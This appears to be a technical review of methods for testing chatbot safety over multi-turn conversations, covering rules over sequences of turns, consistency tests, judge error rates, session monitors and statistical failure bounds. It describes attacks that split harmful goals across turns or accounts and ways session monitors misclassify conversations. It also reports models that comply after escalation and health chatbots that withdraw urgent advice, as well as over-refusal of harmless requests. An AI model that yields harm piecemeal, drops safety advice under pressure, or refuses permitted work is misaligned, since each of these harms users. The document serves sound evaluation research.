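The simplest definition covers one reply at a time. A reply fails if it would be harmful whatever the conversation, as working instructions for a weapon would be. This definition catches a chatbot that gives in on the tenth turn, as long as the tenth reply contains the harm.

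Other failures are visible only across the whole session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates direct harm, where a single message achieves a harmful aim, from cases where it takes several messages together. Suppose someone asks a company's assistant when a colleague finishes work, then what car she drives, then where she parks. Each answer may be acceptable alone, but a stalker could combine them to wait for her at her car.

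The same person could also ask the three questions in separate sessions, as the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs did with parts of their projects. *Magnet* (2026) compared delivering the parts of a harmful goal in one message, over several turns, and in separate sessions. Among failed attacks, outright refusals were less common over several turns than in one message, and least common in separate sessions. For some models, though, splitting the goal barely changed the attack success rate.

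A company may be unable to detect a harmful request that has been split across accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) compares a group that pools its answers with unrelated users who send the same messages. The company sees identical traffic in both cases. A tester can detect the splitting because they opened all the sessions and can combine the answers. But they should record the result as a failure of the service, not of the model, because a model that receives one harmless question has no reason to refuse it.

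### Rules over a sequence of turns

A tester can write session-level requirements as rules over labelled turns. Let hₜ be true if the user's message at turn t states a harmful purpose, and oₜ be true if the reply gives operational help with that purpose, meaning help that someone could act on. The rule "once the user has stated a harmful purpose, no later reply gives operational help with it" is then

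for all s ≤ t: if hₛ, then not oₜ

A program can check this with a small state machine. The machine starts in a Normal state, moves to a Warned state when h is first true, and reports a failure if o is true after that. It describes the requirement instead of the chatbot, so the tester can write it by hand.

A second rule covers harmless pieces that add up. Let K be the set of pieces that together cause harm, and Dₜ the pieces that reply t supplies. The session fails at the first turn where

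K ⊆ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₜ

In the stalking example, K has three members, so the program needs at most eight states to remember which ones have appeared. To test several sessions together, the tester takes the union of the members that appeared in each session.

A chatbot that refuses everything would satisfy both rules, so the tester needs a third: the reply must not refuse a request that the policy permits given everything the user has said so far.

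*SpecGuard* (2026) uses rules like the first to monitor conversations. It describes forbidden patterns in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and converts each pattern into a finite-state machine. When a conversation matches a pattern, the program lists the turns responsible, which would help a tester shorten the conversation. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) notes that simple temporal logic can express a deadline, such as an alarm within k steps, but has no natural way to limit a rate over a rolling window.

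The rules are precise, but someone still has to assign the labels. If a user talks about poisoning a neighbour's dog and then asks for help with a tax form, the tax help shouldn't count as a failure. Under the first rule, a conversation also can't leave the Warned state, even if the user explains that the remark was a joke. Some test conversations never reach the situation a rule covers. The judge that Lin and colleagues use can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail", so these conversations don't have to count as passes.

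### Comparing two conversations

People often disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a borderline request. A relational oracle avoids that question by checking whether the chatbot treats two conversations consistently. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same result for 1.2 and π − 1.2. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers have extended the idea to conversation histories.

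For a chatbot, the tester picks a final question q and two histories, h and h′, that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. The requirement is

|P(complies | h, q) − P(complies | h′, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In other words, the tester decides in advance that two histories ought to lead to the same state and then checks whether they do.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, in effect ran a large test of this kind. Each of 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about one institution of a given type. Nine models received every question ten times by itself and ten times after a neutral factual question about the same type of institution. Asking the neutral question first reduced compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The largest drop was in GPT-5 mini, from 46.0% to 11.5%. This behaviour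 is inconsistent whether or not a chatbot should name an institution. However, the set of questions is narrow, and Jordan kept only those that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once.

In another condition, the user first made a more extreme version of the request, which the models usually refused. Compliance with the original request then rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is less clear that these changes break a reasonable requirement, because the extreme version asked the model to call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed, and a chatbot might reasonably take that into account. Testers should therefore decide which differences are irrelevant before they see the results.

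A kitchen example from Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, shows how to combine several comparisons. A user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut vegetables on it that they will eat raw. We can keep the final question the same ("Can I slice the tomatoes on this board now?") and change what came before:

| History | What the user said earlier | Correct answer |
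|---|---|---|
| A | Cut raw chicken on the board for four guests | Wash the board first |
| B | Cut raw chicken on the board for six guests | Wash the board first |
| C | Cut raw chicken, then washed the board thoroughly | Yes |

A and B should get the same answer, because the number of guests is irrelevant. But a chatbot that always says yes, or always warns about the chicken, would pass that comparison. Either would fail the comparison of A with C, where the answer has to change.

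Deng and colleagues tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations with images. They also combined each conversation's messages and images into a single request, which changed the share of cases handled safely by −10.8 to +6.5 points, depending on the model. The smaller changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The larger ones suggest that some models respond to how information is presented as well as to its content.

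### When the answer should change

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) studies users who explain a legitimate purpose after an unhelpful first reply. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then says they are taking a marketing course. The model still shouldn't help with fraud, but it now has good reason to explain how parody and fan accounts work.

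The researchers started from 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. For each, they listed the harmless information the user needed, about 18 items on average. They then simulated conversations in which the user either explained the purpose or only pushed back, rephrased or stalled. For three of the 14 models, the table shows the share of listed items the model supplied, followed by the average of each conversation's highest harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5.

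| Model | First reply | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% (1.5) | 28.5% (1.7) | 49.9% (2.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% (1.4) | 42.8% (2.1) | 65.4% (2.7) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% (1.5) | 49.6% (3.3) | 75.2% (3.9) |

Both measures accumulate over a conversation, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. Explaining the purpose added more than 20 points of useful information on all three models, but reduced safety somewhat. An attacker can give the same explanation, so a tester needs both measures. The explanation should get the model to provide the harmless items without raising the harm score.

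A tester who ignores unnecessary refusals can easily prefer the wrong system. *TRACE* (2026) reports on several defences for the small public model Llama-3.1-8B, including Self-Reminder and X-Guard. Each of these two cut the average success rate of a set of multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to about 44%, so they would look equally good if judged by attacks alone. But on harmless requests that look suspicious, the model fully complied with 87.5% under X-Guard and only 61.1% under Self-Reminder, compared with 93.0% when undefended.

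Context can also make an acceptable request unacceptable. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a banking agent should grant a request to raise a card's daily cash limit but refuse the same request if it is repeated within 24 hours.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags as harmful, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful replies it misses.

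*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three automated judges against human labels on 600 examples. The panel flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies as harmful and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. By contrast, the judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, flagged 43 of 314 harmless replies (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 harmful ones (1.6%). In all 43 false positives, the model had refused and then added related harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards replies much like these, so this judge might penalise a model for doing what its developers intended.

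Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same 596 human-labelled replies to several judges. Three general language models flagged between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed the general models' verdicts 57–100% of the time. A long, friendly conversation may unintentionally provide similar framing.

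*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies to attacks. One judge had flagged them all as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. Voting wouldn't solve the problem, since on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The selection leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge recognised, so it greatly understates judges' accuracy on all replies, but a tester searching for failures will mostly be looking at flagged replies.

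### Rewording the judge's policy

A judge usually works from a written policy, so its verdicts may depend on how that policy is worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with a relational oracle, which in this case requires a judge to reach the same verdict under two policies that mean the same thing. The judges in the study assessed records of AI agents carrying out tasks, so the results may not transfer exactly to chatbots.

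The researchers reworded a safety policy by changing its sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving its exceptions to the front. Three annotators confirmed that each version kept the original meaning. A judge's verdict can also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers repeated the original prompt three times and subtracted this variation. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

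| Judge | Background variation | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Some effects were larger than these averages. Moving the exceptions changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and new sentence structures changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model among the five, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than when given the same prompt again.

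In Weng and colleagues' figures, judges responded much more strongly to meaningful changes than to meaningless ones, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that the two responses are comparable in strength. The lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe. Rewording had a much smaller effect. Still, an error of a few points can reverse a comparison between two models with similar failure rates.

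They also report that 18–43% of the changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though rewording had no measurable effect on that model, so part of this figure is probably background variation. A tester can guard against both problems by settling the policy's wording before the search, publishing it, and rechecking a sample of verdicts with a reworded policy.

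### False positives in a long search

A false-positive rate of 2.3% sounds low, but a search gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a chatbot never produces a harmful reply, and the judge's errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is 1 − 0.977ⁿ:

| Attempts at one goal | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 90% |

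With 50 attempts per goal, this perfectly safe chatbot would appear to have an attack success rate of 69%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the general relationship for a single attempt. If q is the true failure rate, the judge will report

q′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × q

where FPR is the false-positive rate and TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. With the leaderboard's error rates and a true failure rate of 0.1%, q′ is about 2.4%. Only about 3% of the flagged replies would be harmful. Over 50 attempts, the true success rate would be 5% and the reported one 70%.

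Real errors aren't independent. If the judge makes all its mistakes on a tenth of the goals, misjudging 23% of the attempts at each, then 50 attempts will produce a false alarm on almost all of those goals and none of the others. The safe chatbot's apparent success rate would be about 10%, instead of the 69% expected if errors were independent.

A search that uses the judge's score to choose its next message can amplify the judge's errors, because it keeps the highest-scoring conversations whether the replies are harmful or the judge has misread them. If the judge tends to flag refusals that come with safety advice, the search may produce more of those refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear sign in human ratings that replies became more harmful as attacks progressed. Correcting for false positives also changed which attack looked strongest.

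As a precaution, testers can guide the search with one judge and use another for the final verdict, though the two may share weaknesses. Generating new replies from a saved history shows whether a failure recurs, but a judge may misread similar replies in the same way each time. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the flagged conversations, and every one that testers report individually.

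### Scoring the session as a whole

A session-level monitor scores the risk of an entire conversation, so a tester could use it as an oracle for failures that no single reply contains. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, developed one for what they call conversational risk accumulation (CRA). This occurs when a session violates a policy although a filter that reads one turn at a time rates every turn as low-risk. Whether a session qualifies therefore depends on the filter. The monitor combines three signals:

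- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's original purpose: S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ), where e₀ is a vector representing that purpose and eₜ represents a summary of the conversation at turn t.
- **Accumulated information** measures how much the replies have revealed about each person or organisation: S₂ = Σ wₖaₖ² / Σ wₖᵐᵃˣ. Here aₖ is the share of the listed facts about k that the replies have revealed, wₖ is the total sensitivity of those facts, and wₖᵐᵃˣ is the total for the full list.
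- **Falling refusals** is S₃, the slope of the refusal rate over recent turns with its sign reversed. It is positive when refusals are becoming less common.

The square makes S₂ rise faster as a profile nears completion. If there are five equally sensitive facts about one person, revealing two gives an S₂ of 0.064 and revealing four gives 0.512. The default score is 0.35S₁ + 0.45S₂ + 0.20S₃, where S₁ and S₃ have been rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

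Mishra and colleagues tested the monitor on eight-turn conversations generated from templates, pairing each harmful type with harmless conversations on the same topics. They also trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that combines the signals with features such as reply length. A second version, CRA-Net DA, learns to ignore the type of attack. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. False alarms are the share of harmless conversations flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of harmful ones.

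| Method | AUROC, original | False alarms, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted score is barely better than chance. CRA-Net scored very well until the researchers paraphrased the templates, because it had partly learned their wording. CRA-Net DA was less affected by paraphrasing but did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained it on two types of attack and tested it on a third, its AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.48, depending on the type left out. An AUROC below 0.5 means that it tended to rate harmless sessions as riskier than harmful ones.

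Changes of subject are a particular problem for the drift signal because they also happen in ordinary conversations. In a comparison of three-turn attacks with ordinary three-turn chats, the weighted score had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning that the ordinary chats nearly always scored as riskier than the attacks.

The false-alarm rate was also very sensitive to the threshold. After training on five types of attack, CRA-Net DA flagged all 1,000 ordinary conversations at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers chose 0.492 using those same conversations, so it may not work as well on others. They report that CRA-Net DA caught 100% of harmful test sessions at 0.492 and 90% at 0.476. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of sessions caught, so the 90% is probably the target rate rather than a measured result.

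CRA-Net's main advantages are that it is fast and can score a conversation still in progress. These matter to a company that wants to interrupt a live session, but a tester can wait for the session to end. On this evidence, a language model that reads the full transcript is the better oracle, although its perfect score may mean only that template conversations are easy to classify.

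## Estimating how likely a failure is

A failing conversation that a person has checked proves that a chatbot can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Comparing two models, or deciding whether to release one, requires an estimate of the failure rate and a clear statement of which conversations that rate covers.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small public models on 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with one reply, but a lower rate of 63.9% with 10,000.

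Neither figure is the probability of a harmful reply. The first comes from a single reply per request. In the second, a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries counts the same as one that succeeds half the time. Making that many attempts also gives the judge many chances to mistakenly flag a harmless reply.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a tester draws n conversations independently and in the same way, and x of them fail. The obvious estimate of the failure rate is x/n, but after a run with no failures this gives zero, which is too optimistic. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a range instead. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful replies. If X is the number of failures in n trials, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U satisfy

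P(X ≥ x | p_L) = α/2 and P(X ≤ x | p_U) = α/2

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, intervals made this way contain it at least 95% of the time.

If none of the n conversations contains a failure, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). For 50 conversations without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or 7.1%, so the chatbot could still fail in about one conversation out of 14.

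A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which replaces α/2 with α. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1% then takes 2,995 conversations with no failures, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the tester plans to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,740 conversations.

The tester has to choose n in advance, because checking the limit after every conversation and stopping when it looks good reduces the confidence below 95%. The trials must also be independent, so twenty replies in one conversation do not count as twenty trials. Similarly, 2,995 samples from one saved history give a limit only for that history.

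### Rare failures after one prompt

Several methods estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the change by giving each reply the weight

w = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)

The estimate is the average of w over all the sampled replies, counting harmless ones as zero. If the altered model produces a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. In the paper's tests, this method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

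*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the weights can become so large that the estimate is useless. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators can also return zero or be systematically biased. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that look likely to become harmful, much as a stateful fuzzer returns to promising states.

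Nazeri and colleagues look for a lower limit on the probability of harm that is certain instead of 95% likely. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at each new piece of text. The probability of reaching any branch is the product of the probabilities along the way, so the total for the harmful branches found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm. If the search misses harmful branches, the limit will be lower but still valid, as long as the classifier labels the branches correctly.

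These methods need the model's internals or its exact output probabilities, which companies often don't reveal. They also estimate the risk after one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to a chatbot's general behaviour.

### C3LLM and its graph of questions

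To estimate a failure rate over many conversations, a tester has to define how to draw a conversation at random. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called C3LLM. The main experiments used 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 chemical or biological and 40 related to cybercrime. For each goal, three language models proposed people or books connected with the subject and wrote five questions about each person or book. The researchers kept 100 questions per goal, all related to the goal but less harmful than asking for it directly.

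Each question is a node in a graph. An edge joins two questions if the cosine similarity of their vectors is between 0.4 and 0.8, so neighbouring questions are related but not near-copies. A conversation consists of five different questions, which allows about nine billion sequences per goal.

C3LLM draws a sequence with a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. Here the state is a pair (v, S), where v is the current question and S is the set of questions already used, so that none comes up twice. Unlike a learned state model, this one describes what the user does and not how the chatbot behaves. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues used three kinds of distribution:

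- **Random node.** The program picks each question at random from those it hasn't used, ignoring the edges. In the main experiments, each question also had a 20% chance of starting with a jailbreak, a passage meant to stop the model from refusing.
- **Graph path.** The program moves only along edges, so the conversation stays on related subjects. It chooses the last question first and works backwards. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be similar to the harmful goal.
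- **Adaptive with rejection.** The program reacts to the model's replies. After an answer, it gives neighbours that are at least as similar to the goal as the current question 2.5 times the weight of the others. After a refusal, the less similar neighbours get the extra weight.

The researchers drew 50 conversations for each goal and distribution. A conversation failed if GPT-4o judged that any reply had revealed the information specified in the goal. For cybercrime, the table gives the median 95% Clopper–Pearson limits across the 40 goals.

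| Model | Random node with jailbreaks | Path, any ending | Path, ending near goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

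Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues highlight a certified lower limit of over 70%, which they found for DeepSeek-R1 with random questions and jailbreaks. It corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations on a typical cybercrime goal. For chemical and biological goals, the same model and distribution had a median lower limit of 55%. Nova Premier's 0–7% is the interval for no failures in 50 conversations. The researchers attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content, so the result describes the whole service, not only the model.

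On cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b failed more often when the questions were related, even though only the random questions came with jailbreaks. This suggests that the content of the history matters, as in the experiments on escalation, although a walk along edges also visits well-connected questions more often. Requiring an ending near the goal raised the lower limit in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and subject but reduced it for gpt-oss-120b on chemical and biological goals, so the effect is less consistent than the researchers claim.

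They also ran the original sets of five questions as fixed conversations and argue that such benchmarks can significantly underestimate the risk. C3LLM's lower limit exceeded the failure rate of the fixed conversations by more than five percentage points in 173 of 1,632 cases, or about a tenth. The comparison is demanding because it sets a lower limit against an ordinary estimate, but it doesn't show that fixed conversations usually give misleading results.

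### What the limits cover

C3LLM's limits hold for conversations drawn from the chosen distribution, as judged by GPT-4o, but an attacker doesn't have to draw from that distribution. For a single goal, even with an upper limit of 7.1% on uniformly drawn sequences, more than 600 million five-question sequences could succeed every time. An attacker needs only one of them, or could use a question that isn't in the graph.

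A high lower limit on the failure rate is more informative about attackers than a low upper limit. If at least 72% of random conversations produce a failure, an attacker can match that rate by drawing conversations at random, and a cleverer attacker may do better. But 50 conversations without a failure can't rule out an attacker who nearly always succeeds when allowed 50 attempts. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 7.1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 50 new conversations is 97.5%.

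The limits don't apply to ordinary users either, because the questions all come from harmful goals. To estimate how often ordinary conversations fail, a tester would need a distribution based on real use.

### Lumos, a language for specifications

A limit means little without its distribution, so testers need to state the distribution precisely. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this, in which one short program defines how to draw a conversation, what counts as success and how to compute the limits.

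Their twelve-line example implements a three-turn version of C3LLM's graph-path test. `estimateProb` sets the confidence level, number of samples and statistical method. `sample` picks a first question, then an unused neighbour, then another. The program sends each question to the model with the history so far, and `toEstimate` records whether all three replies were safe. A programmer can make the test adaptive by adding a condition that chooses the next question based on whether the model complied.

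Lumos can also compute limits with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no results. Hoeffding limits are less precise for rare failures. After 50 conversations with no failures, the two-sided 95% upper limit is 19% with Hoeffding, compared with 7.1% with Clopper–Pearson.

Lumos runs the program afresh for each sample, but the samples are independent only if nothing else carries over. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require outside tools, including judges, to keep no memory between runs and not to change during the test. The chatbot must also meet these conditions, so saved memories or an update during the test would invalidate the limits. Lumos can't detect either on a company's servers.

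A Lumos program gives the same kind of limit as a custom script. Its advantage is that other people can read exactly which conversations the limit covers and change one part of the program without rewriting the rest.

### Multiplying the safety of single turns

Long conversations take a lot of resources to test, so a tester may want to measure how often a single turn is safe and multiply to estimate the safety of a whole conversation. If each turn is independently safe with probability 0.99, the chance that 20 turns are all safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. At 0.95 per turn, it is about 0.36.

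The product is a valid lower limit if each turn has at least a 0.99 chance of being safe after every safe history and for every message the user might send. If 0.99 is only an average, the share of 20-turn conversations that are safe throughout can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 99% if the same 1% of conversations fail at every turn, and 80% if a different 1% fail at each turn. Both limits assume that the average is 0.99 at each of the 20 turns. A tester who measures only first turns can't assume that, given the decline that Salmani and Lewis found in longer conversations.

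### Certified robustness with modes and persistence

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to obtain a better guarantee than plain multiplication. They represent the history as a vector and group similar vectors into modes, which roughly correspond to kinds of conversation. Let a be the lowest probability, over all modes, that a conversation stays safe and in the same mode for one more turn. Let b be the lowest probability that it stays safe while changing mode. If the modes don't overlap, a conversation of k turns with τ changes of mode is safe throughout with probability at least

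a^(k − τ) × b^τ

In the researchers' example, a is 0.98, b is 0.7, and a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. The formula guarantees at least a 24% chance of no failure. They compare this with 12%, from multiplying 0.9 by itself 20 times. But if a turn that changes the mode can have as little as a 0.7 chance of avoiding failure, plain multiplication has to use 0.7 for every turn, which guarantees only 0.08%. The gain over plain multiplication is therefore larger than they report, and it comes from assuming that only three turns change the mode. A user who could force a change at every turn would reduce the formula's guarantee to 0.08%.

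Liu, Chong and colleagues' second idea is persistence. The safety margin is the distance from the conversation's vector to the nearest unsafe one. A system is persistent if, from any safe state and for any permitted user action, the next turn has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a fixed share of the margin. A conversation of k turns is then safe with probability at least βᵏ. They write that this bound is better than the one from plain multiplication when β is greater than p, the worst-case probability that a single turn is safe.

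By definition, β can't be greater than p, because a turn that is safe and also keeps its margin can't be more likely than a turn that is merely safe, and both probabilities have to hold in the worst case. Persistence alone therefore can't improve on pᵏ. In the experiments on LLaMA-2, the estimates were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, but with 100 samples per mode, the one-point difference is well within the sampling error.

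The complete method certified that GPT-4o would stay safe in at least 55% of five-turn conversations and 32% of ten-turn conversations, compared with 44% and 20% from plain multiplication. For LLaMA-2, it certified safety in at least 2% of 20-turn conversations. Even if correct, these figures are too low to be reassuring about long conversations.

The figures also depend on assumptions that a real user can easily break. The theorem allows users to react to the model's replies, but every message must be within five single-character edits of a prepared one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who asks a different question, as Liu, Chong and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also requires the result for the worst possible edit, whereas the experiments used the share of safe replies after 100 random edits. The researchers found the modes by grouping safe conversations, and these may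 not include the kinds of conversation an attacker would create.

They tested conversations that escalated towards a harmful request, and GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn ones, above the certified 55%. But these conversations followed fixed templates and didn't adapt to the model's replies. GPT-4o stayed safe on only 29% of goals against the escalating attacks of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues. The goals and scoring were different, so this doesn't disprove the theorem, but it shows why nobody should treat 55% as a guarantee against adaptive users.

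### How many clean runs a sequence needs

Testers can also start a long process from prepared points along it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this method for AI agents attempting dangerous tasks. The tester divides a task into milestones, starts the agent several times just before each one, and records whether it gets past. Success here means that the agent does something dangerous, so the tester hopes for a clean sheet, meaning no successes.

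How much a test with no observed safety failures proves depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Suppose the agent must pass k milestones, has a small probability p of passing one on each attempt, and can make B attempts in total, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failed attempt sends it back to the start, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about Bpᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!, which grows much faster with B.

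If an agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each of four milestones, ten test runs at each would still all be clean, meaning the agent never passed, 2.5% of the time. If each failed attempt erases all the agent's progress, its chance of finishing within B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts. Doubling the clean runs to 20 per milestone raises the formula's limit from 169 to 2,427 attempts, and the limit with kept progress from 10 to 19.

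The gap is much wider for large budgets. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 0.01% chance of passing four milestones, again at 97.5% confidence, a tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if each failure erases all progress and about 16 million if failures erase none.

Chatbot users can be in either position. Someone who has to open a new session after each refusal starts over, but a programmer who can resend a saved history keeps all the progress made before the refusal. A tester should therefore assume full retention when the interface allows resending. In an ordinary chat, the refusal stays in the history and may make the next attempt harder, so neither formula fits exactly.

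All these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the chance of passing a milestone in real use, after any possible history, is no higher than the chance from the prepared starting point. Their method doesn't test this assumption, and a hidden common cause can make it false. Suppose an attack has two stages, and a chatbot fails at both on 10% of harmful goals and at neither on the rest. Testing each stage separately, on freshly chosen goals, would show a 10% success rate for the attack at each. Multiplying those rates would predict that 1% of full attempts succeed, but 10% actually would.

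## A stateful test of a chatbot, worked through

A tester can combine the methods described so far into one campaign. This section works through an example in which the campaign, the chatbot and its failure rates are invented. Numbers from real studies appear with the study's name.

The chatbot belongs to a public health service and tells people how soon they should see a doctor. Nurses wrote its policy, which lists symptoms that need same-day attention. In every test, the user has one of these symptoms, and nothing they say later makes it less urgent. The correct advice on every turn is therefore to see a doctor today.

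Real health chatbots have failed at this task. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to hold conversations of up to ten turns with three chatbots that serve people in India, South Africa and Kenya through WhatsApp. The chatbots recognised emergencies early on but backed down when the user played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had just developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. A test that stopped after the first correct answer would have missed these failures.

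### Labels, states and the oracle

A judge gives each reply one of three labels:

- **Firm:** the reply clearly tells the user to see a doctor today.
- **Hedged:** the reply weakens this advice, for example by calling the visit optional, or leaves it out.
- **Withdrawn:** the reply tells the user that they can wait. It gets this label even if it also contains a warning.

The state model has three states: neutral, borderline and unsafe. A session starts in the neutral state and returns there after a firm reply. A hedged reply puts it in the borderline state. Once any reply withdraws the advice, the session becomes unsafe and counts as a failure. Unsafe is an absorbing state, meaning that a session can never leave it.

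The chatbot may correct itself on the next turn, but the user may already have decided to stay at home. Jamil and Schmitt use the same reasoning in their medication study, where a later safe reply doesn't cancel an earlier unsafe one.

Their study also shows that the middle label is the hardest to get right. In the sample that physicians checked, GPT-4o labelled 72 replies "leaky", but the physicians judged 34 of them unsafe. A similar judge would put many failed sessions in the borderline state, so a person should read a good share of the hedged replies. The tester also needs some sessions about minor symptoms, to catch a chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor.

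### Messages and resets

The tester defines eight message classes. The table gives the probability, invented for this example, that a message of each class moves the session from one state to another. The remaining probability is the chance that the session stays in the same state. A neutral session never becomes unsafe in one turn.

| The user … | Neutral to borderline | Borderline to unsafe | Borderline to neutral |
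|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the symptom | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| asks what could cause it | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| mentions a friend who recovered | 15% | 6% | 35% |
| asks how to feel more comfortable | 20% | 8% | 30% |
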